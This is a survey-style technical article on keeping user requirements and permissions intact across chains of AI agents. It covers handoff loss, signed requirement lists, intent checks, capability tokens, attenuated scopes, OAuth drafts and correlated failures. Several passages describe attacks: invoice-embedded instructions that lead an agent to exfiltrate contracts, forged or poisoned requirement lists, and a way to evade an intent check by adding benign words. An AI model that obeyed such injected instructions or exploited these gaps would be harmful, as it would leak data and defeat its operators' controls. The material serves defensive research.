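The tests are deterministic and involve no language model. The 20 variants of each fault share a template and differ only in details such as names and amounts, so 65.6% means that 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and domain got through. Neither this figure nor the zero estimates the risk to a real system. The tests are more useful for showing which faults each rule stops. For example, turning off complete mediation let 24 of the 128 combinations through again, while turning off the check on growing authority let none through, because other checks caught the same faults.

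### When a requirement becomes a remark

None of this protects a condition that nobody put in a field. Suppose the user asks A to pay an invoice once the warehouse confirms delivery. A asks B to pay the invoice and mentions that confirmation is still outstanding, but doesn't say that payment must wait for it. B then sends C an order to pay 4,900 euros, without mentioning the delivery. The payment is under the limit and goes to an approved supplier, so every certificate in the chain holds.

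*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a requirement can be passed on as a mere remark. In each of 1,296 episodes, a model reviewed an office task and correctly identified something that had to happen first, such as a security approval. A separate model call wrote the handoff. An executor then saw the handoff, but not the full policy, and chose an action.

When the handoff stated the requirement in full, the requirement always remained binding and the executor never took a forbidden action. When the handoff left the next agent to handle the approval, the requirement was no longer binding in 76.7% of episodes, and the executor took a forbidden action in 60.8%. After compression over several hops, 97.2% of requirements were no longer binding, but the executor took a forbidden action in only 31.9% of episodes. The absence of a forbidden action is therefore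 weak evidence that the handoff preserved the requirement.

Sun and colleagues also restored four items to a set of damaged handoffs: an instruction to stop, the missing prerequisite, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation instead lowered the rate to 1.6%, but it left the handoff damaged, which matters if another agent relies on it later.

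These rates are probably much higher than an ordinary system would produce. The researchers chose handoff styles likely to weaken a requirement, and they told the executor to treat mere caveats as no obstacle. One model also simulated the "several hops" in a single response. The differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

Restrictions on how information may be used are also easily lost. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 scenarios in which sensitive facts came with restrictions such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well each item survived a summary, from 0 if it was absent to 1 if it was intact. Restrictions averaged about 0.80 when summaries had no length limit but about 0.57 when they were capped at 25 words, while the facts needed for the task stayed near the maximum. This could easily happen if a summariser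 keeps what the next agent needs to finish the job, because the agent can finish it without the restriction.

The phrasing of a restriction also affected how often models leaked. With a vague hint such as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini disclosed the sensitive fact in 73% of cases, but explicit restrictions brought disclosure below 15% in all three models tested. Putting the permitted audience in a structured field eliminated leaks in the two main models, but when Wang and colleagues filled that field with the wrong audience, 44 of 48 outputs leaked.

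A lost fact can make an agent too strict as well as too lax. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested agents that vet a bank's customers. In one case, the agents failed to escalate when information about a hidden owner went missing. In another, a customer only shared a name with a politically exposed person. The agents found the details that cleared the customer, but lost them in a handoff and escalated the case.

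When facts had to cross two boundaries between agents, an orchestrator with sub-agents lost 22 of 26 discovered facts running on Qwen2.5-32B and 1 of 18 on gpt-4.1-mini. A single agent lost none, since it had no handoffs. The counts are small, and neither model is recent.

Stronger models leave out fewer details when they hand on a request, but they still leave out some. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator describes coding work to a sub-agent in free text. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the name of a required field but did not pass it on. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each did this in 4 of 18 builds. They were told to include relevant context, but not to copy the specification word for word.

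### How losses build up over several hops

Repeated handoffs may distort a message, depending on the conditions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that distortion accumulated in chains of machine translation, and that longer chains generally did worse. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) found almost no loss under different conditions.

Zeng wrote briefs that each contained twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for what, and sent them through six hops. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to reissue the whole brief in one of five formats. By the end, a strong model had preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters had preserved between 61% and 82%. Giving the strong model some analysis to do at every hop made its messages longer but hardly changed their accuracy.

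The task probably explains the contrast with the other experiments. Zeng's agents had to copy, whereas most agents in a commercial chain turn a request into something else, such as a plan or a payment order. Instructions also affect fidelity. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisits an earlier telephone game with 15 agents and attributes the game's high fidelity to an instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible".

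Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In tests with the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third hop. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. If A misunderstands the user, agents that copy accurately will pass the misunderstanding on to the bank.

Small errors can add up when models do more than copy. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 degraded documents by an average of 25% over 20 interactions. Most of the models tested handled Python code without loss, and newer models may do better on other kinds of documents.

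In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) separated the possible causes of loss in a chain. Liu built 56 small text games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain, which took eight rounds to reach about the level the single agent reached in four.

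Giving each new agent the complete record removed the loss, so changing agents did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Asking writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

These games involve discovering rules rather than obeying instructions, but the remedy seems likely to carry over. B should write its order from the user's original request, not A's paraphrase. This is easy enough within one firm but harder for C, because the original request may contain details the firm does not want to share with a payment company.

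### Turning sentences into fields

Another option is to turn the user's sentences into fields at the start, while the original is still available, and then protect the fields. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on made-up office tasks. An orchestrator extracts each requirement as an exact quotation from the request and pairs it with a condition that software can evaluate. Ordinary code signs the list and later checks the final decision against it. The invoice request might yield the quotation "once the warehouse confirms delivery" and the condition that a delivery field is set to "confirmed".

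With the small model Qwen3-8B, attacks led to decisions that broke a requirement in 69.4% of runs when agents exchanged structured messages without checks, and in 9.0% of runs when they used signed lists. The software also caught 78.7% of the bad decisions, compared with 59.0% for a language model that saw the same information.

Signing made the most difference when an attacker rewrote the list in transit. With an unsigned list, the software checked the decision against forged conditions and let through a violation in 79.2% of runs. Signing prevented all such violations, but the system did this by refusing to act in 97.9% of runs, so an attacker could still block nearly all work.

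A signature cannot correct a requirements list that was already wrong when it was signed. Chen and colleagues inserted one malicious line before the orchestrator extracted the requirements. The violation rate rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In every violation under this attack, the list was corrupted but validly signed.

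They then designed a filter for the extraction step. It blocked every violation from these attacks, but it also refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The blocking result is a best case, because the filter's word lists came from the attack templates. A larger model would presumably extract requirements more accurately, but the signature would still cover only what the model had extracted.

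### Comparing a subtask with the original goal

It is also possible to check meaning directly at each hop. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, proposes a central service that must approve every delegation in a chain of agents working for US federal agencies. The service is ordinary software, and it enforces seven properties:

- Authority never grows along the chain.
- Every subtask still serves the user's original goal.
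- The policies that applied at the start continue to apply.
- An auditor can trace each action back to the person who authorised it.
- After the service detects a violation, it limits how far the damage can spread.
- Agents make only the calls on an approved list.
- Agents return only approved types of output.

The second property is the only one that requires a judgement about meaning. The service compares each subtask with the user's goal rather than the last agent's paraphrase, so small shifts cannot add up to a large one unnoticed. It rejects subtasks that contain suspicious words such as "exfiltrate", then uses a small language model to check whether the subtask contradicts the goal. If the model flags a contradiction but the subtask contains ordinary office words such as "verify" and no suspicious ones, the service overrules the model. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker who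 knows the rule could presumably exploit it by adding "verify" to a subtask.

The language model detected 1.7% of malicious subtasks before Patil fine-tuned it on 190 examples of government delegations, and 88.3% afterward. In a separate test with more sophisticated rewording, the intent check caught only 3 of 23 attacks (13%).

Some requests would defeat any check of this kind. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe a support programme or the sale of personal data to insurers. Patil argues that no fixed rule can classify such sentences correctly in every case. The same conclusion follows from the truncation theorem, because the two requests differ only in their purpose, which the sentence omits.

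Patil verified the six other properties with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model of a system can reach. The checker covered 2.7 million states and found no violations. This is evidence about the design, but the running code could still contain mistakes. Patil excluded the intent check because it is probabilistic, so the model checker did not cover the property closest to what the user wants.

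The full system stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark and blocked none of the 366 harmless scenarios. But Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and acknowledges building each attack so that one of the checks could catch it. The checks on calls and outputs also scored perfectly without the intent check, so the benchmark cannot show whether checking intent stops any additional attacks.

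When the intent check misses something, the other properties still confine an agent to approved calls and outputs. Those limits would not help the user who wanted to wait for the delivery, because C has permission to pay 4,900 euros to an approved supplier.

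## Passing on limited permissions

Permissions are easier to carry down a chain than the meaning of a request, because software can compare two sets of permissions without understanding the task. If every hop follows the attenuation rule, and $P$ is the set of things a party may do, then

$$P_C \subseteq P_B \subseteq P_A \subseteq P_{\text{user}}.$$

If each party passes on only a subset of its permissions, C receives nothing that the user did not grant. The same would hold after thirty hops, because the subset relation is transitive. Attenuation needs only a comparison of permissions at each hop, whereas guarantees about behaviour require someone to match each party's guarantee to its neighbour's assumption.

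The result covers what C receives through one chain. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation between agents can branch and merge, so C may hold other permissions too. For example, a payment company's agent works for many clients and may hold permissions from all of them.

### The confused deputy

Suppose another client asks C to pay a bill from account 17, which belongs to the firm. The client has no right to use that account, but C does, so the bank makes the payment. Since 1988, security researchers have called a program in C's position a confused deputy. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) describes such a program as combining a resource named by the caller with its own authority.

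In 1966, before the problem had a name, Dennis and Van Horn introduced a remedy called the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. If C can act only with the token that came with the request, the other client would need to send a token for account 17, which it does not have. A holder can weaken a capability before passing it on but cannot strengthen it.

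Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let a holder do this without contacting the issuer. The holder adds a condition, such as "only before Friday", and computes a new signature from the condition and the old signature. Later holders can add conditions but cannot remove any, because they never see the earlier signature. Asor (2026) points out in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* that checking a macaroon requires the same secret key as creating one. A bank that could check the firm's macaroons could therefore forge them. Another format, Biscuit, uses public-key signatures, which anybody can check but only the key's owner can produce.

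### A scope that narrows at every hop

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adapts attenuation to language-model agents in a design called the Agentic Principal Chain. Every tool call passes through a gateway, which is ordinary software outside the model. For each session (one task from start to finish), the gateway keeps a record that no agent can edit.

Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may touch ($R$), the types of action it may take ($K$), the classes of data it may handle ($D$) and the combinations of actions that are forbidden ($X$). At each hop, the software combines the delegator's scope with a scope for the delegate's role:

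$$S_1 \sqcap S_2 = (R_1 \cap R_2,\ K_1 \cap K_2,\ D_1 \cap D_2,\ X_1 \cup X_2).$$

The delegate gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes. Any combination forbidden in either scope stays forbidden, since a longer list of prohibitions leaves the delegate less freedom.

The session also has a damage budget. Each resource has a score from 0 to 1, which by default depends 40% on how many people or systems it affects, 40% on how hard the damage is to reverse and 20% on how sensitive the data is. Muruaga scores a calendar entry at 0.14 and a company's main database at 0.88. Each action uses some of the budget. By default, a delegate's ceiling is 70% of its delegator's. Other ceilings limit things like the number of hops and the number of irreversible actions.

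In the invoice example, suppose the scores are 0.04 for the invoice mailbox, 0.10 for the supplier list, 0.20 for the payment account and 0.60 for a folder of confidential contracts. The user starts with a budget of 1. A reads the mailbox before delegating to B, and B reads the supplier list before delegating to C:

| Party | Resources | Actions | Data classes | Budget left at the handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
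| User | mailbox, contracts, supplier list, payment account | read, email outsiders, pay | internal, confidential | 1.00 |
| A | mailbox, contracts, supplier list, payment account | read, email outsiders, pay | internal, confidential | 0.70 |
| B | supplier list, payment account | read, pay | internal | 0.49 − 0.04 = 0.45 |
| C | payment account | pay | internal | 0.343 − 0.14 = 0.203 |

C can make one payment, which leaves 0.003. If an attacker takes over C, the contracts are out of reach.

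Muruaga's theorem generalises this. A party's reach is the set of resources that are in its scope and that it can still afford:

$$\text{Reach}_i = R_i \cap \{\, r : \text{score}(r) \le \text{ceiling}_i - \text{spent}_i \,\}.$$

The theorem is that $\text{Reach}_i \subseteq \text{Reach}_{i-1}$ at every hop. It holds because the resources can only shrink, the ceiling can only fall, and each delegate starts with its delegator's spending already counted against it. The 70% factor isn't needed for the proof, because without it the reach might stay the same from hop to hop but still could not grow.

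The budget limits only the number of actions. The design doesn't check the details of individual calls, so C could use its one payment to send 50,000 euros. The firm would need a separate limit on the amount.

Strict narrowing can also require agents near the top to hold permissions they never use. A never pays anyone, but it must hold permission to pay so that it can pass that permission down to C. In this chain, the agent that reads emails from strangers also has the widest permissions.

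### Two delegates on one budget

Suppose B has two invoices to settle and hires two payment agents, C1 and C2, at the same time. B has 0.35 of its budget left after reading the supplier list. Each delegate inherits the 0.14 spent so far and has 0.203 left, enough for one payment of 0.20. Together they spend 0.40, more than the 0.35 B had left.

The theorem still holds on each branch, because B had access to the payment account. But it compares only one delegate with its delegator, so it does not limit what several delegates can do together.

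Muruaga's proof requires each delegate's recorded spending to be at least its delegator's. Copying the delegator's figure at the handoff satisfies this only until the delegator spends more. If B hires C and then makes a payment, B has 0.15 left and cannot pay again. C, still using the copied figure, has 0.203 left and can pay when B can't, which contradicts the theorem.

The bound covers all the agents only if they share one live ledger of everyone's spending. The ledger must also check and deduct in a single step before each action, or two simultaneous requests could both be checked against 0.203. With such a ledger, C1's payment brings the total to 0.34, and the gateway refuses C2's.

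B could avoid a shared ledger by giving each delegate a separate share of what is left. This is safe but wasteful, because an equal split gives each of them 0.175 and neither can make a payment of 0.20.

A firm can run a live ledger at its own gateway. Using the ledger is harder when C1 and C2 belong to different payment companies, because both would have to check it before every payment.

### When permitted actions add up to a theft

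A is allowed to read the confidential contracts and email suppliers. Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions for A to send the contracts to an outside address. Reading the contracts and sending the email are both within A's permissions, so a gateway that checks each call separately would allow the theft.

The fourth part of the scope deals with this. The gateway records which types of action have been taken in the session. If the list of forbidden combinations includes "read confidential" with "email outsiders", the gateway refuses whichever of the two comes second. The record covers the whole session, so the gateway also blocks a theft in which one delegate reads a confidential file and another sends it.

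A list of forbidden pairs can miss longer sequences of actions. For example, an agent might read a file, copy it to a less protected place and send the copy to a colleague, without any two of these steps forming a forbidden pair. Muruaga therefore also lets the list include ordered sequences of three or more actions.

Muruaga proves that no series of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome, under three conditions:

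- For every prohibited outcome, the list contains some pair of actions that the outcome cannot happen without.
- The gateway checks requests one at a time. Otherwise one delegate could read while another sends, before the gateway has recorded either action.
- The list does not change during the session.

The proof is short. A prohibited outcome requires both actions of some listed pair, and the gateway would have refused the second. Most of the difficulty is in writing a complete list. The guarantee also ends with the session, so an agent that carries a file's contents into a later session can send them.

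Some legitimate tasks need a forbidden pair of actions, such as reading a contract and emailing it to the supplier who signed it. The user can authorise both actions when the session starts, which removes the pair from the list. This check then no longer stops a theft that uses the same two actions.

### What the checks stopped and what they cost

Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers try to divert them. To simulate a model that an attacker fully controls, the test inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Across 609 pairs of a task and an attack, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

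| Type of attack | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The list of forbidden combinations stopped most of the theft. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came from a separate check that compares each action with a task description written before the session starts. Of the 18 attacks that got through, 14 used the same type of action as the task. If the user asks for a calendar event, a check on action types cannot distinguish that event from one the attacker creates.

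The result of zero successful data thefts depends on the list of forbidden combinations and on how tools are labelled. Muruaga wrote a separate list for each domain and reports that three to nine forbidden pairs, plus some longer sequences, were enough. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, a complete list blocked all 544 data thefts, but removing one pair let 39.9% of them succeed. On a third benchmark, two data-export tools got past the checks because the classifier had labelled them as writing tools.

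The gateway lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points when it refused all actions that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. With approval available, the rate fell from 68.8% to 58.8% in banking but did not fall in travel. In a direct comparison, an earlier system, Progent, also let no attacks through, with about the same completion rate.

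Muruaga tested delegation itself with 99 scenarios on chains of two to eight hops. The software allowed the 23 legitimate cases and refused the other 76, as intended. These scenarios check that the code follows the model on cases Muruaga devised, and Muruaga does not list delegates working in parallel among the topics they cover.

### What an OAuth token records

When a chain crosses organisations, the bank sees only the token that arrives with the request, not the firm's gateway. Most of these tokens on the web follow OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. A service called an authorization server issues the tokens.

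*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020; RFC 8693) is the existing standard for passing access on. B sends the authorization server the token it received and gets back a new one for the next service. The new token can name the user and the party now acting, with each earlier party nested inside.

The new token may be narrower than the old one, but the standard doesn't require it. The bank is also supposed to ignore the earlier parties when deciding whether to allow a request, since the standard treats their names as "informational only". If a server in the chain issued an overly broad token, the bank would still see a valid token with a list of names.

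Cancelling A's old token may not cancel C's new one, depending on how the operator has set up the server.

### Drafts that make narrowing checkable

Several proposals from 2026 would let the bank check the narrowing for itself. In Asor's design, the bank receives the whole series of tokens. Suppose B's token allows payments of up to 5,000 euros to approved suppliers until Friday, and C's allows up to 4,900 euros to one supplier until tonight. The bank then checks that:

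- every signature is valid, and the first token comes from an issuer it trusts
- each token contains a digest of the one before, so nobody can attach C's token to a more generous parent
- each token is at least as strict as its parent, the chain is within its maximum length and nothing has expired
- C can prove that it holds the private key named in its token
- no token is on the bank's latest list of cancelled tokens
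- the payment itself fits C's token

If C's token omits the limit on the amount, the bank refuses it, because a missing limit would mean no limit. The bank also refuses a token that contains any type of limit it does not recognise. It can make these checks without contacting the firm, except to fetch the list of cancelled tokens from time to time. If its copy of the list is old, the bank might accept a cancelled token.

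These tokens can limit the amount of a payment, unlike Muruaga's scope. But Asor's check keeps no record of earlier payments, so a limit of 4,900 euros applies to each request separately, and C could present the same token twice. Limiting the total would require a shared ledger that somebody updates, and offline checking avoids relying on that kind of service. Asor also notes that the format does not limit how many delegates B creates, and that B's own broader token remains valid after B makes a narrower one for C.

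Niyikiza's tokens work in much the same way and specify which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain of narrowing links in the header of a web request. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) narrows permissions through Token Exchange and explicitly leaves out budget ledgers.

Other drafts concentrate on recording the delegation. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a signed record for each hop and forbids any record from granting broader permissions than the one before. The authorization server must sign every record. The delegating agent's signature is only recommended, although without it a compromised server could invent a delegation. The server can also pause and ask the user to approve a hop. The draft covers only chains in a single line and leaves converging paths for later.

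*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the list of earlier parties. *HDP Agentic Delegation* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed record of what each agent declared it was doing. Such records help mainly with audits after the event.

| Draft | Version | Expires | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
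| Asor | 01, September 2026 | 7 March 2027 | Narrowing that the bank can check offline |
| Niyikiza | 01, June 2026 | 17 December 2026 | The same, for named tools and their arguments |
| Hassan | 01, September 2026 | 6 March 2027 | A chain of narrowing links in a request header |
| Kumar | 02, August 2026 | 3 March 2027 | Narrowing through Token Exchange |
| Liu and colleagues | 00, June 2026 | 8 December 2026 | A signed record of each hop |
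| Prasad and colleagues | 01, June 2026 | 17 December 2026 | A verifiable list of earlier parties |
| Dalugoda | 01, August 2026 | 4 February 2027 | A signed record of declared actions |

All seven are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth. No working group has adopted any of them, and each expires after six months unless renewed.

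There are many more such drafts. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one participant in the OAuth group counted 32 drafts about agents in six months, seven of them on how delegation works. The chair said the group's existing documents would take priority. But the group's charter, in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol*, now includes delegation to automated agents that act across organisations, so a shared standard may eventually follow.

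Even with a perfect token format, the bank would still need to know whose key it is trusting. Reece (2026) lists requirements for such standards in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, and separates obtaining an organisation's key from establishing that the key belongs to that organisation. Software can solve the first problem, but the second always requires some initial act of trust. Reece adds that the two parties need to establish this trust only once, because later keys can be linked to the first.

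### Staying within the limits

Reece assumes, as Ciliberto and colleagues do with the Airlock, that the agent can act only by the route being checked. If C instead pays with the payment company's own password, the series of tokens may be valid, but it doesn't affect the payment.

An agent that uses its token can still misuse the permission it has. In Muruaga's InjecAgent tests, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded even with a complete list of forbidden combinations, because the action was within the agent's scope.

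Attenuation therefore limits what C can do with the permission it received, but it doesn't guarantee that C will do the job well. C could stay within every limit by never paying anybody, which would leave the invoice unpaid.

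## Combining reliability figures along a chain

A language-model agent can fail at a task it usually completes, so its certificate often gives a success rate, such as "98% of test orders paid correctly". The user wants to know what share of invoices pass through every hop in the chain without a mistake.

If agents fail independently, the reliability of a chain is the product of their separate rates, so five hops at 98% give $0.98^5$, or about 90.4%. Without independence, the separate rates do not determine the rate for the chain. Suppose B and C each handle 90% of invoices correctly. If both fail only on scanned invoices, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. If B fails only on scans and C only on foreign invoices, and no invoice is both, the chain succeeds 80% of the time. Multiplying the rates would give 81% in both cases.

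### The independence condition

Write $E_i$ for the event that party $i$ keeps its guarantee. The chain rule of probability always holds:

$$P(E_1 \cap \dots \cap E_n) = P(E_1)\, P(E_2 \mid E_1) \cdots P(E_n \mid E_1 \cap \dots \cap E_{n-1}).$$

The second factor is how often party 2 succeeds on the tasks where party 1 succeeded. A certificate usually gives a different number, party 2's success rate on its own tests. In the example with scans, C succeeds on 90% of all invoices but on 100% of those that B got right.

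Multiplying the certified rates therefore needs an added assumption. Bhardwaj and colleagues state it as a fifth condition, on top of the four that a handover must meet when contracts simply hold or fail. If B hands work to C, and $E_h$ is the event that the handoff invariant holds, the condition is

$$P(E_C \mid E_B \cap E_h) = P(E_C \mid E_h).$$

The condition is that, once the handoff is sound, knowing that B kept its contract doesn't help predict whether C will keep its own. This condition can fail even if every handoff is perfect. For example, B and C might run on the same model and struggle with the same kinds of invoice.

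If all five conditions hold, the pair succeeds with probability at least $p_B\, p_C\, p_h$, where $p_h$ is the reliability of the handoff. This last factor is easy to forget. For five agents at 98% each and four handoffs at 99% each, including the handoffs lowers the bound from about 90.4% to about 86.8%.

### Bounds that need no independence

Without the fifth condition, the separate rates still limit what the chain can do. For $n$ parties with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds are

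$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \ \le\ P(\text{all succeed}) \ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

The lower bound describes the worst case, in which no two parties fail on the same task. Their failure rates then add up, so five parties that each fail on 2% of tasks cause 10% of tasks to fail. The upper bound holds because a chain cannot succeed more often than its least reliable party. Both bounds can occur, so tightening them requires more information than the separate rates.

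| Chain | Floor | Product | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hops at 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.98 |
| Four hops at 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 |

In the first row, a cautious user loses almost nothing by using the floor instead of the product. In the second row, the floor is zero and therefore useless, because four agents could each fail on a different quarter of the tasks, and then no task would get through the whole chain.

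For a chain of $n$ hops, the floor is zero whenever the average success rate is $1 - 1/n$ or less. This threshold is 90% for ten hops and 98% for fifty, so the parties' separate rates guarantee nothing about a long chain unless the parties are very reliable. A 90% guarantee over twenty hops requires the parties' failure rates to average no more than 0.5%.

### When the product is too low and when it is too high

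For two parties that must both succeed, the exact rate is

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov},$$

where the covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, is positive if the two tend to succeed on the same tasks. Positive dependence therefore makes the product cautious. Agents that find the same invoices hard waste fewer tasks than agents that each fail on different ones.

Dependence can also be negative. If B and C share a time limit, C may run out of time on the invoices that B checks most carefully. The product of their reliability figures then overstates the reliability of the chain.

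For longer chains, the product of the agents' success rates still does not overstate the chain's reliability if the successes are positively associated, which roughly means that success by some agents never makes success by the others less likely. Checking that each pair is positively dependent is not enough. Suppose three agents process 100 invoices. All three succeed on 16, each of the three possible pairs succeeds without the third agent on 22, and all three fail on the other 18. Each agent therefore succeeds on 60 invoices. Each pair succeeds together on 38, slightly more than the 36 expected under independence, so every pair is positively dependent. But the product of the three success rates is 21.6%, while the chain succeeds on only 16% of invoices.

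The error runs the other way when one agent checks or backs up another, because the user then cares about how often both fail. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of bad orders. If they were independent, both would miss only 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.9, the rate is

$$0.1^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.091.$$

Out of 1,000 bad orders, the first checker misses 100, and the second catches only 9 of those. A firm that multiplied the two checkers' failure rates would expect the second checker to catch 90.

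Voting has the same problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider three agents that each succeed 61% of the time and decide by majority. The majority fails 33.8% of the time if the agents fail independently, but about 37% of the time under one joint distribution that fits the measured correlations.

Using one model throughout a chain can raise the share of tasks that pass every hop while making the checks nearly useless. Which effect matters more depends on the consequences of a failure. A firm that can easily resubmit a rejected invoice might accept more failures to get a checker that catches wrong payments.

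### How often two agents fail together

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this dependence on 18,000 two-agent tasks from retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or screening a customer against a watchlist. One agent handed its work to the other, and ordinary code scored both, so the scores did not depend on a model's judgement. They fixed their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The first agent always ran on the model mistral-small-24b. The second ran on the same model, on ministral-8b from the same vendor, or on gemma-3-12b-it from a different vendor. Each pairing ran 6,000 tasks, and the first agent failed on 38% to 39% of them in all three pairings.

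| Second agent | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both failed, if independent | Share of failed tasks on which both failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different vendor | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

A "failed task" here is one on which at least one agent failed. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. If the agents failed independently, the ratio would be 1.

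When both agents were instances of the same model, 90.0% of failed tasks were failed by both. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the dependence between their failures, but it remained far above what independence predicts.

Once the models differed, switching to a different vendor had no consistent effect. The share of joint failures rose from 73.6% to 79.4%, but this is misleading because Ministral-8b, a weaker model, failed alone on 757 tasks, which lowers the share without making its failures any less related to its partner's. The odds ratios, 131 and 107, avoid this problem, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that dependence would fall at both steps, and they report that the second prediction failed.

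In a handoff, the second agent might fail only because the first gave it bad input. To test this, the researchers also had agents work on the same task without seeing each other's output. Sharing a model again raised joint failures significantly, so bad input cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers changed a third agent while one pair kept the same model, that pair's dependence did not change.

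The models in the main experiment were small and failed often. When the much stronger grok-4.5 took the first position, it failed on 1.7% of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent failed on 5.9%. Both failed on 33 tasks, compared with about 2 expected if their failures were independent. The first agent handed its work to the second, so bad input may explain much of the excess.

The experiment tried only one substitute from each vendor category, and the substitutes differed in ability as well as origin, so it is weak evidence about vendors in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that models from the same company did share more errors. The effect was small, about 2 to 7 percentage points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The paper measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong,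 which differs from what the experiment measured. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even across companies.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is closer to the null result. When small models estimated quantities, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the data, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

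Newer models' errors may overlap less. According to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the error sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This is encouraging for using one model to check another, but the errors are not independent. Two independent checkers that each erred on 10% of items would have an overlap of about 5%.

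Long before language models, software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote among their outputs, but an experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that the versions often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with twelve language models and 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five versions came from one model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

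*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that vendor labels are weak evidence of independence, since vendors train on overlapping data, and recommends measuring the correlation directly. This is awkward for a delegation chain, because somebody has to know how two organisations' agents did on the same tasks.

### A floor from joint records

If such records exist, they can support a much better guarantee than the separate rates can. Bhardwaj and colleagues turn them into a certificate that assumes nothing about how failures depend on each other.

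Each of $m$ agents either succeeds or fails on a task, so there are $2^m$ possible joint outcomes. With four agents there are 16, from "all succeed" to "all fail". Nobody knows the probability $x_c$ of each outcome $c$, but the records show how often each agent succeeded, how often each pair succeeded together and perhaps how often each group of three did. The method finds the lowest probability of complete success that fits these figures:

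$$\min_x\ x_{\text{all succeed}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_c \ge 0,\quad \sum_c x_c = 1,\quad L_S \le \sum_{c\,:\,S \text{ succeeds}} x_c \le U_S .$$

Here $S$ is any agent or group in the records, and $L_S$ and $U_S$ are the ends of a confidence interval for its joint success rate. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly. If all the intervals are correct, the true probabilities are among the candidates, so the minimum cannot exceed the true rate. The researchers make the intervals wide enough that they all hold at once with 95% confidence. They assume that the tasks are independent draws from one mix, but not that the agents fail independently.

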